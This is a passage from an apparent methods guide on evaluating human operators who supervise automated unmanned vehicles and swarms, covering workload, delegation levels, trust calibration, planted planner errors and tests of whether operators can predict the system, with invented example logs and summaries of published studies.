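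Hart's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, found that operators who gave more attention to the mission tended to perform better, especially at tracking targets. Operators with higher utilization were better at searching for and destroying targets but worse at tracking them. Hart attributes the worse tracking to operators hindering the planner, so extra activity may have done harm even when they had time for it. These operators had a low workload, but this did not necessarily reduce their performance, since they did better in some respects and worse in others than people with a moderate workload in an earlier study.

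Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times generally decreased over the four hours, but so did people's ability to keep their attention on the mission. Faster responses may come from practice, so they don't by themselves show that an operator has become more engaged.

### Too much to do

Being too busy can also hurt performance. In the missile experiment mentioned earlier, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested people with 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and performance was significantly worse with 16. For automated road vehicles, Coventry University reports that five were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming a remote supervisor. Converting either result into a utilization limit would require knowing how long people spent on each missile or vehicle.

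According to Sibley and colleagues, a 2009 study by Cummings and Nehme found that performance was best at a middle level of utilization and worse when utilization was high or low. The best range may depend on the task and the software, so this finding does not show that 70% is too high or 40% too low in the invented mission. High utilization can also result from poor performance, because an operator who struggles takes longer over each task and so spends more time busy.

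An evaluator can find a suitable range by giving the same operators different numbers of tasks, in varying order, and seeing where they start to miss events. The replanning experiment described earlier similarly varied how often the planner prompted operators.

Overload is a practical concern for the US Air Force, which plans to have fighter pilots direct unmanned aircraft called Collaborative Combat Aircraft while flying their own. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned at a conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators and that connecting everything would "risk drowning people in the data". The article includes no workload measurements, so it does not show how many aircraft a pilot could direct. Past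 proposals have ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter.

An evaluator could test this by having pilots fly the same simulated missions with and without the extra aircraft. The evaluation should measure how well they fly their own aircraft and how quickly they respond to the others.

### What a low intervention rate means

The four interventions in run B are a good sign if only four problems needed the operator and the operator handled them all in time. If nine problems needed the operator, the operator missed five. The intervention rate is four per hour in both cases, so the evaluator has to compare the interventions with a list of problems that the automation could not solve alone.

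When an operator misses problems, other evidence can help explain why:

| What happened | Likely reason for the low intervention rate |
|---|---|
| Few problems needed the operator, who dealt with them all in time | Good automation and an attentive operator |
| The operator missed problems, had little else to do and was looking elsewhere | Inattention |
| The operator missed problems while busy with other work | Overload |
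| The operator looked at the problems but did nothing | Misunderstanding, or too much trust in the automation |
| No problem needed the operator | Good automation, but no evidence about attention |

The last row matters most for reliable systems. If nothing goes wrong, an attentive operator and an absent one both intervene zero times. The evaluator can plant problems, but a small number provides only weak evidence of attentiveness. For example, an operator who notices 70% of problems would still catch four out of four about 24% of the time.

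## Measuring how much control is delegated to automation

An operator who intervenes four times in an hour has probably left most of the mission to the automation, but the intervention rate does not show how much. An evaluator can determine the delegation level by placing the system on a published scale, or by using the log to count decisions and mode changes and to measure time.

### Scales of automation

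In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. Clare reproduces their scale in a review of ways to divide work between people and computers. The table below paraphrases the scale.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer shortens the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
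| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the operator objects in time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then tells the operator |
| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the operator only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to tell the operator |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the operator |

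In the simulator described earlier, scheduling is at level 5, because the planner's proposed schedule takes effect only if the operator accepts it. The most automated software that Cummings and Mitchell tested was at level 6 for weapons, because it fired them unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Levels of automation have an order, but the steps between them are not equal, so averages can mislead. If a system makes half its decisions at level 1 and half at level 10, the average is 5.5, although no decision was near the middle of the scale. Reporting the share of decisions at each level is better.

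A single level also hides differences within a task. Clare reports that Sheridan came to think the scale too narrow, because a person and a machine can share a task. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the invented mission, the vehicles might take photographs and fly their routes almost without help while the operator chooses between plans. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reports that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens suggested high automation for the first two stages, but less for choosing and acting when a mistake could be serious.

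Clare uses a later scheme that divides decision-making into three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving, the generator produces possible plans, and the decider picks one. Each role gets a score from −2 (the automation does it alone) to 2 (the person does it alone). In the simulator, the planner generates most of each schedule but the operator makes the final choice, so a single score would be wrong for at least one role.

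### Letting the operator choose how much to hand over

These scales describe how a system works, but operators may want more help at some moments than at others. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman proposed letting the operator decide during the mission how much to delegate, as a manager decides how much detail to give an assistant. In the example mission, the operator could request photographs of the northern sites and leave the rest to the planner, specify which vehicles to use as well, or draw every route by hand.

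Miller and others built this idea into software called Playbook. It groups common tasks into "plays", like those of a sports team, and the operator selects one from a set of templates. Clare notes that Playbook worked in an experiment but may be too limited for complex and uncertain missions, because operators cannot tell the planner directly what they want.

When an interface lets the operator leave parts of a request unspecified, an evaluator can measure delegation by what the operator leaves out. For example, if each request involves choosing the vehicle, the order in which it visits the sites and the route, an operator who chooses only the vehicle has delegated two of the three choices.

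### Counting decisions

For the invented log, the evaluator can sort every decision by who made it.

| Invented log | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the automation made alone | 150 | 60 |
| Plans the operator reviewed and accepted | 30 | 10 |
| Decisions the operator made | 20 | 30 |
| All decisions | 200 | 100 |
| Delegation if accepted plans do not count | 75% | 60% |
| Delegation if accepted plans count | 90% | 70% |

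The operator's own decisions include rejecting 10 of the 40 plans in run A and 2 of the 12 in run B.

Whether accepted plans should count depends on whether the operator compared them with the current plan or accepted them without reading them. It is rarely possible to tell from a log which happened, so the evaluator should report the percentage both with and without accepted plans, along with how long the operator kept each plan open.

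The result also depends on what counts as a decision. If the log for run A included 200 automatic speed corrections, delegation would rise from 75% to 87.5% (350 of 400) even though the operator did nothing differently. One solution is to list the choices that the operator could realistically make before the test, and count only those.

Delegation can be low because the operator chose to keep control or because the design required it. In the invented mission, the operator has to approve every plan, so the automation could have made at most 160 decisions alone in run A and 88 in run B. The operator delegated 150 of these decisions in run A (94%), but only 60 in run B (68%). The plain percentages, 75% and 60%, understate the difference between the two operators' choices.

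### Counting time and changes of mode

When a vehicle can either drive itself or follow the operator's manual commands, the evaluator can measure the share of time it spends in each mode. If the operator controls vehicles by hand for 12 of the 240 vehicle-minutes in each of two runs, both runs have 95% delegation by time.

The number of mode switches shows how the operator divided those 12 minutes. If the operator in run A took manual control eight times for 90 seconds each, and the operator in run B took it twice for six minutes each, the logs contain 16 switches for run A and 4 for run B, counting each return to automatic control. Frequent switching may mean that the operator was correcting small problems quickly or could not decide whether to rely on the automation.

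Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) logged both measures in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*. Sixteen people each completed two five-minute missions with one ground robot in a mock disaster area while solving puzzles. The robot could follow a set route on its own, or the participant could drive it remotely (teleoperation). In one mission, the screen also showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's laser sensor.

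Among the 14 people whose data the researchers analysed, the extra scores did not significantly change the number of mode switches (p = 0.241) or the share of teleoperation (p = 0.173). But with the scores, people changed mode sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040). Logging only the number of switches would miss this kind of difference. The result is tentative because the researchers tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests. A warning also sounded whenever a score rose, so the sound may explain the faster switching.

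The share of teleoperation was hard to interpret. The study's abstract links greater use of teleoperation to higher trust in the system, but according to its discussion, people with low trust strongly favoured teleoperation when they had the scores, while people with high trust used the two modes about equally. The researchers had also advised participants to switch to teleoperation when the situation changed, so some of the driving by hand was people following instructions. They excluded the clearest case of an operator refusing to delegate, a participant who never used the automatic mode and said she had "zero trust in any robot system".

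*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the percentage of takeovers to measure how a pilot and an AI system share control. In the paper's simulator of a crewed fighter, the AI system recommends taking over altitude and heading, and the pilot accepts or refuses. Average mission performance was 64% without assistance, 81% with an autopilot and 89% with the AI system's recommendations. However, the paper gives no sample size or significance tests, and the session with recommendations came last in both rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A percentage of takeovers would also count ten seconds of automatic control the same as ten minutes, so an evaluator should record how long each takeover lasts.

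### Weighting decisions by consequence

An operator can delegate hundreds of minor decisions and keep the few important ones, so the evaluator can weight each decision by how much harm a mistake would do. For example, if a tenth of the decisions in each run could lead to the loss of a vehicle, the evaluator might count each of these as much as ten routine ones.

| Invented log | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
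| Serious decisions the automation made alone | 0 | 6 |
| Serious plans the operator accepted | 5 | 2 |
| Serious decisions the operator made | 15 | 2 |
| Weighted delegation if accepted plans do not count | 39% | 60% |
| Weighted delegation if accepted plans count | 59% | 75% |

In run A, 180 routine decisions and 20 serious ones have a total weight of 380. The automation made 150 of the routine decisions alone, so its weighted share is 150/380, or 39%. Run A delegated more than run B by the plain count but less by the weighted count, because its operator kept most of the serious decisions.

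The ranking depends on the weight of ten, so the evaluator should fix the weights in advance, as with task values, and check whether other plausible weights change the result. A weight can also include the chance of a mistake. For example, a choice with a 10% chance of delaying the mission by 20 minutes has an expected delay of 2 minutes, while one with a 1% chance of a 60-minute delay has an expected delay of 0.6 minutes.

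### Who sets the level of autonomy

A vehicle's level of autonomy can change during a mission, and either the operator or the automation may have the authority to change it. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared three arrangements in a simulated wilderness search, in which one person supervised 200 robots looking for five missing people:

- Adaptive autonomy: the robots changed their own level, and the supervisor only sorted the items they found.
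- Adjustable autonomy: only the supervisor could change the level.
- Mixed initiative: both could change it.

The robots looked for belongings as well as people. When the supervisor confirmed that an item belonged to a missing person, robots with the authority to change their own level began searching more closely around it.

In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the arrangement did not significantly affect the number of people found or the estimated probability of success. Hardin and Goodrich then slowed the robots and halved their chances of detecting things, which made human guidance more important. They acknowledge that these settings were less realistic.

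The second experiment had 18 participants. Mixed initiative gave the highest probability of success, about 57%, but tied with adjustable autonomy on the number of people found. Adaptive autonomy came last on both measures. The reported tests compare all three arrangements at once, so they do not establish that mixed initiative was better than adjustable autonomy, in which the supervisor sets the level. The evidence for an advantage of mixed initiative on the main task therefore comes from one measure in one of the two experiments.

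The supervisor's work benefited more clearly. When only the supervisor could change the level, robots were idle 18% of the time, sometimes because the supervisor had not noticed that they had finished. Under mixed initiative, robots were never idle, and supervisors sorted items in an average of 550 simulator time steps instead of 923. But supervisors wasted some of the robots' time by sending them to distant areas when closer robots were free.

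An evaluator needs to log the level of automation and whether the operator or the software changed it, because two missions can have the same share of automatic control regardless of which one chose it.

### Changing the planner's goals

Operators can also influence automation without taking back any decisions. In the experiment described earlier, Clare and colleagues let some operators change the planner's priorities during the mission. Clare points out that this differs from changing the level of automation, because it changes the goals the vehicles plan for but not how autonomous they are.

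Operators who could pick only one priority at a time changed the planner's goals an average of 28.3 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine priorities. The first group may have had to switch back and forth because they could not enter two priorities together, so their higher count does not necessarily mean they kept more control. Goal changes should therefore be counted separately from takeovers and rejected plans.

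The single-priority interface worked well when the orders had one main aim. In the mission with changing orders, its users found more targets than the other groups during the first five minutes, when the aim was to search for new ones. But three of them destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Operators had to approve weapon launches themselves, so leaving a decision to a person does not guarantee that they will make it correctly. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, training or the design caused the mistakes.

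### Faster decisions and weaker awareness

A higher level of automation may save time but leave the operator less aware of what the vehicles are doing. *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) tested this with ten military helicopter pilots in a simulator. Each pilot had three unmanned aircraft and received requests from other units to borrow them. The pilots fitted these requests into their plans without help, with a set of workable alternatives, or with one recommended solution.

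Average response time fell from 25 seconds without help to 18 with alternatives and 17 with a recommendation. Pilots rated their workload lowest with the recommendation and highest with the alternatives, perhaps because they had to compare the options. When the simulation froze and pilots had to mark where the three aircraft were, their average error was about 25% larger with the recommendation than without help. Roth and Schulte suggest that pilots remember a plan better when they work it out themselves.

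These are trends at most. The researchers describe their results as not significant, although they later call the difference in position errors significant. The response times may also have differed because pilots without help had to use buttons that were further apart.

The experiment also shows why the level of delegation a design offers can differ from how much pilots actually delegate. Pilots who received a recommendation could choose a different aircraft for the task or pick from all the workable solutions. Roth and Schulte do not report how often pilots did so. A pilot who confirmed every recommendation would have delegated more than one who kept changing them, even with the same version of the software.

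### Trust, overtrust and lack of time

Trust is the operator's belief that the automation will help achieve the goal when the outcome is uncertain. High delegation is reasonable if the automation is reliable and the operator knows it, but it can also come from overtrust, which is more trust than the automation's performance justifies. Operators may also delegate because they have no time to check the automation. Rebensky and colleagues cite research by Biros and others in which people under a high workload used automation even when they did not trust it much.

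Their own experiment helps to separate trust from use. Forty-one people each supervised four simulated aircraft in four five-minute missions, classifying what the aircraft photographed as friendly, enemy or neutral. The software gave a different amount of help in each mission:

- Manual: the participant chose every label.
- Advice: the software suggested a label, and the participant entered one.
- Consent: the software selected a label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
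- Veto: the software labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could check it afterwards.

Participants identified more targets correctly with the consent and veto versions than with the other two, and reported less stress and workload. However, as the level of automation rose, more participants failed to correct the software's wrong labels. The overall score could easily hide this because the software correctly labelled 22 of the 24 targets it found, so a participant who never checked a label would still have got 92% of them right.

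Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.262), so higher trust does not readily explain the uncorrected errors. The design may have mattered more, since the veto version let people finish the mission without opening any labels. But the researchers, who used the number of photographs people took by hand as a sign of distrust, had removed six people with unusually high or low photograph counts or trust ratings. Removing them may have hidden some of the link between trust and behaviour.

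Delegation also depends on an operator's earlier experience. Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, had 12 people supervise a simulated armed ground vehicle whose aim was poor, medium or good. People who started with the poor version later drove the better ones by hand farther than people who had started with the good version. An evaluator who saw only the later missions might have concluded that the first group needed to intervene more.

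Freedy and colleagues also propose a score that compares the risk of leaving the vehicle alone with how often the operator overrides it:

Relative expected loss = Σ(*Pᵢ* × *Cᵢ*) / *K*

*Pᵢ* is the chance that the automation fails in trial *i*, *Cᵢ* is the loss from that failure, and *K* is the number of overrides. Suppose three trials have failure chances of 10%, 20% and 30%, and each failure would cause a 10-minute delay. The expected loss is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 minutes. Dividing this by two overrides gives a score of 3, and dividing it by six gives a score of 1. A high score suggests that the operator overrides too rarely for the risk, and a low score suggests too often.

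The score is undefined for an operator who never overrides, who may be the most overtrusting. It also doesn't depend on when the overrides happen, so an operator who steps in during the safest trials gets the same score as one who steps in during the riskiest. Freedy and colleagues plotted expected loss against overrides and saw separate groups of overtrusting, undertrusting and properly trusting behaviour, but all the data came from one person and they ran no statistical tests.

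### Planting wrong proposals

An evaluator can avoid both weaknesses by planting errors in the planner's proposals, then counting how often the operator accepts a wrong proposal and how often they reject a right one. Suppose the evaluator had made 8 of the 40 plans in run A and 3 of the 12 in run B clearly wrong, for example by sending a vehicle further than its battery allowed.

| Invented test | Run A | Run B |
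|---|---|---|
| All plans accepted | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Wrong plans accepted | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Right plans rejected | 8 of 32 (25%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |

The operator in run B accepted a larger share of the plans but made better choices. In run A, the operator accepted three quarters of the wrong plans and three quarters of the right ones, so these decisions were unrelated to whether the plans were right. The evidence for run B is limited because only three of its plans were wrong. Still, someone who rejected two of the 12 plans at random would have picked two wrong ones only 4.5% of the time.

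An operator whose trust is warranted rarely accepts the automation's wrong plans or rejects its right ones. Accepting most wrong plans while rejecting few right ones suggests overtrust, and rejecting many right plans suggests too little trust. An operator who is short of time can produce the same counts as one who trusts too much, so the evaluator also needs to check what else the operator was doing when each wrong plan arrived.

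The operator in run A was busy for 70% of the mission. Suppose five of the eight wrong plans arrived while the operator was handling another problem, and the operator accepted all five but rejected two of the three that arrived during quiet periods. Lack of time would then be a more likely explanation than overtrust. The evaluator could test this by repeating the mission with fewer other tasks.

If the operator accepted wrong plans just as often in quiet periods, the cause could be overtrust or an inability to recognise the errors. Showing the operator the same plans after the mission, without time pressure, would help distinguish the two. If the operator then finds the errors, they could have found them earlier but did not look closely enough. Otherwise, they may need better training or a clearer display.

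Too many planted errors, like too many planted emergencies, keep operators unusually alert. Spreading a few errors over many missions avoids this, but collecting enough of them takes longer.

The evaluator also has to be sure which plans are right. An operator may reject a plan because of one of the implicit goals described earlier, so the evaluator should ask the operator why before counting the rejection as a mistake.

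## Measuring whether operators can predict what the system will do

Mental-model accuracy, which Steinfeld and colleagues include in their common metrics, concerns what the operator expects before a plan appears, whereas planted errors test whether the operator recognises a wrong plan once it is on the screen. An operator who knows that the planner ignores headwinds can watch the one vehicle flying into the wind. Without that knowledge, the operator has to check all four vehicles or risk missing a delay.

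### Asking for a prediction

An evaluator can test what the operator expects in five steps:

1. Pause the mission, or send a question while it continues, before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Ask for a prediction that the log can confirm or refute, with a fixed set of answers and a deadline.
3. Record the answer and how confident the operator is in it, from 0 to 100%.
4. Continue the mission without telling the operator whether the answer was right.
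5. Compare the answer with what the system did.

| What the operator predicts | Example question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicle will take a new task | Which of the four vehicles will the planner send to the site that has just appeared? | Right or wrong |
| What a command will change | If you give site 12 high priority, which vehicles will change course within a minute? | Share of the four vehicles answered correctly |
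| When the automation will fail | Will vehicle 3 fail to reach site 7 in the next ten minutes unless you help it? | Failures predicted, and false alarms |

Operators' predictions need separate scores for the tasks the automation completes and the tasks it fails, because failures are rare. If the automation fails on 5 of 100 tasks, an operator who always predicts success is right 95% of the time but never foresees a failure.

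Operators can change the outcome they were asked to predict. Suppose an operator predicts that vehicle 2 will take a task, then rejects the plan that gives it to vehicle 3. The evaluator should score the prediction against the planner's proposal, since the final assignment partly reflects the operator's choice. To check predictions about what a command would do, the evaluator can run a copy of the mission in a simulator, with the operator giving the command, and see what changes.

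A test of whether operators can predict the effects of commands should include some commands that change nothing. In *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017), 72 people watched videos of simulated robots, some of which moved at random while the rest followed a pattern. People identified completely random movement less reliably than any of the three patterns. Operators may also expect a command to have an effect when it has none, and a test in which every command changes something would miss this.

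Questions about the present do not test prediction. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what an operator needs to know when searching for a target with a group of robots, such as where the robots are, how far they are from the target and how much time is left. An operator could know all of this and still not know where the robots will go next. Hunt and colleagues' task, naming the colour of an aircraft that had vanished, also measured how well people kept track of the group. Like the question about the four vehicles, it had four possible answers, but none was a prediction.

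### Interviews, concept maps and questionnaires

Researchers more often ask people to describe their mental models. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that they usually do this in structured interviews, sometimes asking people what they are thinking while they do another task. Operators can also draw a concept map, a diagram of the system's parts with labelled links between them, or fill in a questionnaire about how the system works.

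These methods can reveal beliefs that the evaluator would not have thought to ask about. An operator might say in an interview that the planner "punishes" slow vehicles, which questions about the next task would not have revealed. But a correct description can be too vague to predict what the planner will do. "It considers distance, battery and priority" is true of many planners, but an operator could not use it to predict which vehicle will go when the nearest one has a low battery.

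In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain how algorithms ranked social media posts. People who named several factors rarely said how the algorithm combined them. The researchers point out that such an explanation is hard to disprove, because some combination of the factors would probably fit whatever the algorithm did.

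Researchers have no agreed method for describing mental models. In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) say a key question is how to survey them validly, and the subject still had its own workshop in 2026, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Some researchers instead use people's performance as an indicator of how accurate their mental models are, as Bansal and others did, according to *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021). However, an operator who doesn't understand the system can also perform well if its planner is good.

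Evaluators can sometimes infer what an operator predicts from the operator's actions, without asking. A group of robots may need time to settle after one command before it can respond well to the next, so a good operator has to predict when it will be ready. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, compared when people gave a command with the best possible time to give it, and found that people could learn to come close to that time. This method does not interrupt the operator, but it requires a task for which the evaluator can calculate the best time.

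### Scoring the invented answers

Suppose the evaluator asked 20 questions in each run of the invented mission about which of the four vehicles would take a new task.

| Invented answers | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Corrected for guessing | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 95% interval for the share correct | 26% to 66% | 48% to 85% |

With four vehicles to choose from, someone who knows nothing would get about a quarter of the answers right. If the operator knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the share correct is *p* = *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). Solving for *k* gives the correction:

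*k* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75

For run A this is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.27, and for run B it is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. The correction assumes that the operator either knows the answer or guesses at random, but an operator may rule out two of the vehicles and guess between the others.

The intervals show how far chance could have moved each result. They use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than simply adding and subtracting a margin from *p*:

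[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For run A, the formula gives 45.8% plus or minus 20 percentage points.

The two intervals overlap between 48% and 66%. This does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The difference is 25 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to 50, so the operator may have predicted much better in run B or no better. The evaluator would need about 60 questions per run to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

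Even that assumes the answers are independent. An operator who misunderstands how the planner treats low batteries may get every low-battery question wrong, so eight of them provide little more information than one. The answers also come from a single operator. Asking ten operators 20 questions each would be more useful than asking one operator 200.

### Scoring confidence

An operator who predicts wrongly but is unsure may check what the vehicle does. One who is confident and wrong probably won't, which can lead to overtrust. The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches the results:

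Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and someone who always states 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the operator stated 80% confidence in every answer in run A. Each of the 9 right answers adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the 11 wrong ones adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score, which is the average over the 20 answers, is 0.37. If the operator had stated 45%, the true share of right answers, the score would have been about 0.25. Overconfidence accounts for the other 0.12.

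Suppose the operator in run B stated 70% every time. That matches the 14 right answers out of 20, and the score is 0.21. The operator could do better still by knowing which answers were doubtful. If the operator stated 90% for ten questions and got nine right, and stated 50% for the other ten and got five right, the score would fall to 0.17 with the same 14 right answers.

The Brier score can also be good for someone who knows nothing. A person who guesses among the four vehicles and states 25% confidence scores about 0.19, which is better than 0.21. One solution is to report the share correct next to the Brier score. Another is to have the operator divide 100% among the four vehicles and add up the squared errors for all four. A guesser who gives each vehicle 25% then scores 0.75. If the operator gives the chosen vehicle the confidence stated above and splits the rest equally, the score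 is 0.86 in run A, which is worse than the guesser's, and 0.48 in run B, which is better. But dividing 100% four ways takes longer during a mission.

### Disagreeing with a plan and failing to predict it

An operator can predict a plan correctly and still dislike it. Linegang and colleagues traced such conflicts to goals that the operator and the planner do not share, but they did not measure how well operators predicted plans. Their evidence that operators struggled to understand the software's plans comes from a 2005 review of the Navy's programme. The review also found that operators had trouble describing the mission in the form the software required, so a plan may surprise an operator who understands the planner well but entered something other than what they meant.

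Asking two questions about each new task helps to separate disagreement from misunderstanding: which vehicle would you send, and which will the planner send?

| Operator would send | Operator predicts | Planner sends | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Vehicle 3 | The operator understands the planner but disagrees with it |
| Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | The operator wrongly expects the planner to share their view |
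| Vehicle 3 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | The operator agrees with the plan but did not expect it |

More training on how the planner works might help in the last two cases. In the first case, the operator needs a way to enter the missing goal into the planner.

Linegang and colleagues expected a new kind of display to reduce these conflicts. They argue that a display built only around what operators ask for would hide the goals that programmers built into the planner. Their prototype map draws one boundary around areas where an enemy could detect a vehicle and another around areas where the vehicle could be lost. The operator can break the second boundary down by cause of loss, such as enemy weapons, bad weather and the vehicle's remaining range.

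Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive about the prototype, while those who knew the software less well also criticised some of the ideas behind the display. Linegang and colleagues say their theory predicts harsher criticism of features linked to the planner's built-in goals. The feedback is a weak test of the theory because both praise and criticism of those features could fit it. Prediction questions would be a stronger test. If the display works, operators who use it should be better than operators with an ordinary map at predicting when the planner will take a detour to avoid detection.

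### Predicting where a swarm will go

A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, without a central plan. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), people used different displays to predict what a swarm would do. Walker's dissertation gives fuller results from what appears to be the same experiment. The 26 participants each watched 24 simulations of 256 robots and drew on a touch screen the area they expected the swarm to cover after 30 seconds. They could revise their drawings during the simulation.

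The robots gathered at a point, moved off in one direction or spread out. One display showed every robot, another showed only the swarm's centre and two ellipses around it, and two others showed a few selected robots. The score was the area that the drawing and the final swarm had in common, divided by the total area that either of them covered:

Accuracy = area in both ÷ area in either

Scores range from 0% for a drawing that misses the swarm to 100% for a perfect drawing. Extra area lowers the score, so drawing a huge shape to be safe does not help.

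Participants predicted about as accurately when the display showed the centre and ellipses (51.2%) as when it showed every robot (50.5%). They did worse with the displays of selected robots (45.5% and 46.9%). In a survey afterwards, most preferred to see every robot, and the centre and ellipses came a distant second. The survey alone would have suggested a difference between these two displays that did not appear in the participants' predictions.

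| Behaviour | Accuracy of all predictions | Accuracy of predictions in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Gathering at a point | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Moving in one direction | 40.0% | 25.4% |

The score makes spreading out look easier to predict than it was. Walker points out that the same small slip of the finger lowers the score more when the swarm covers a small area. Suppose a drawing has the right shape but is 2 metres too far to one side. The accuracy is 80/120, or 67%, for a square swarm 10 metres wide, and 1,520/1,680, or 90%, for one 40 metres wide. An evaluator can avoid this by also reporting the error in metres.

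Early predictions are more useful because they leave time to act, but they were less accurate. The overall differences between displays were also not statistically significant in the first 15 seconds (p = 0.436). Before comparing scores, evaluators should therefore fix, or at least record, how far ahead operators have to predict. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of all these differences, because they treated about 1,650 drawings by 26 people as independent.

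In another of Walker's experiments, 21 people steered a swarm past obstacles to a goal. The simulation paused three times per trial so they could draw where the swarm was. They drew it less accurately with one of the displays that showed only selected robots than with the display that showed every robot, but they did not take significantly longer to reach the goal. They may not have needed the exact outline of the swarm to steer it, so it is worth asking about things that affect the operator's decisions.

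The direction of an error can also suggest its cause. In the experiment in *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, people watched groups of triangles that represented robots and predicted where the centre of the group would be. The researchers had previously found that people placed the centre of a motionless group too far in the direction the group seemed to be heading. If an operator in the invented mission expects vehicles to arrive 30, 40 and 50 seconds earlier than they do, the operator may be forgetting the headwind, a mistake that is easy to correct. Errors of the same size, some early and some late, would suggest that the arrival times are hard to predict.

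### Displays that explain an agent's reasoning

Designers can also try to improve the operator's mental model by having the software explain itself. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested this with participants who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, meaning how much the agent revealed about its recommendations. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

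Performance, trust and usability ratings increased with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Earlier research had found that transparency had benefits but also increased workload and slowed responses. Experiments have had conflicting results on whether people trust an agent more when it also shows how uncertain it is.

Participants may have performed better without being able to predict the agent. They saw its recommendations before choosing, so the explanations may only have helped them judge the plan in front of them. To test prediction, an evaluator could ask participants which plan the agent will recommend before it does so, then remove the explanations and ask about new missions. If people who had seen explanations predicted no better than people who had not, the explanations had helped them check the agent's plans without teaching them how it works.

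### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An operator can correctly predict what a system will do while misunderstanding how it works. Popowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social-media posts. The experiment involved no vehicles, but its method could also be used with an automated planner. Each person studied a feed ranked by one algorithm and tried to work out the rule. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, at first with feedback on each answer and later without. They also described the rule in their own words, and two researchers rated how closely each description matched the actual rule.

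People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met three conditions, and 54% of the time for the others. As guessing between two posts gives 50%, the corrected scores are 0.70 and 0.08. The conditions were:

- The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind.
- The algorithm follows a single idea instead of a mixture.
- People applying the same idea reach the same results as the algorithm.

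The complexity of the algorithm mattered less. People could predict a language model that ranked posts by how well they were written, but few worked out a simple algorithm that counted commas. If the same conditions apply to planners, operators should find it easy to predict a planner that always sends the nearest vehicle, and hard to predict one that adds up distance, battery level, priority and switching time.

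People were right 97.5% of the time when their description fully matched the rule and 55% of the time when it was completely wrong. But 8% of all participants scored at least 80% with a description that matched the rule weakly or not at all. One of them ranked shorter posts higher and got 87% right, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In the posts she saw, length happened to correlate with that ratio.

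In the invented mission, an operator might believe that the planner sends the nearest vehicle, when it actually sends the one that can get there first. These are usually the same vehicle. The evaluator can tell the rules apart by making a new task appear close to a vehicle that is busy for the next ten minutes. An operator who relies on distance will wrongly name that vehicle. Interviews help the evaluator choose which cases to set up by showing which mistaken rules operators believe. The evaluator can also ask for a reason after each answer, though this takes more of the operator's time.

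### Easy questions

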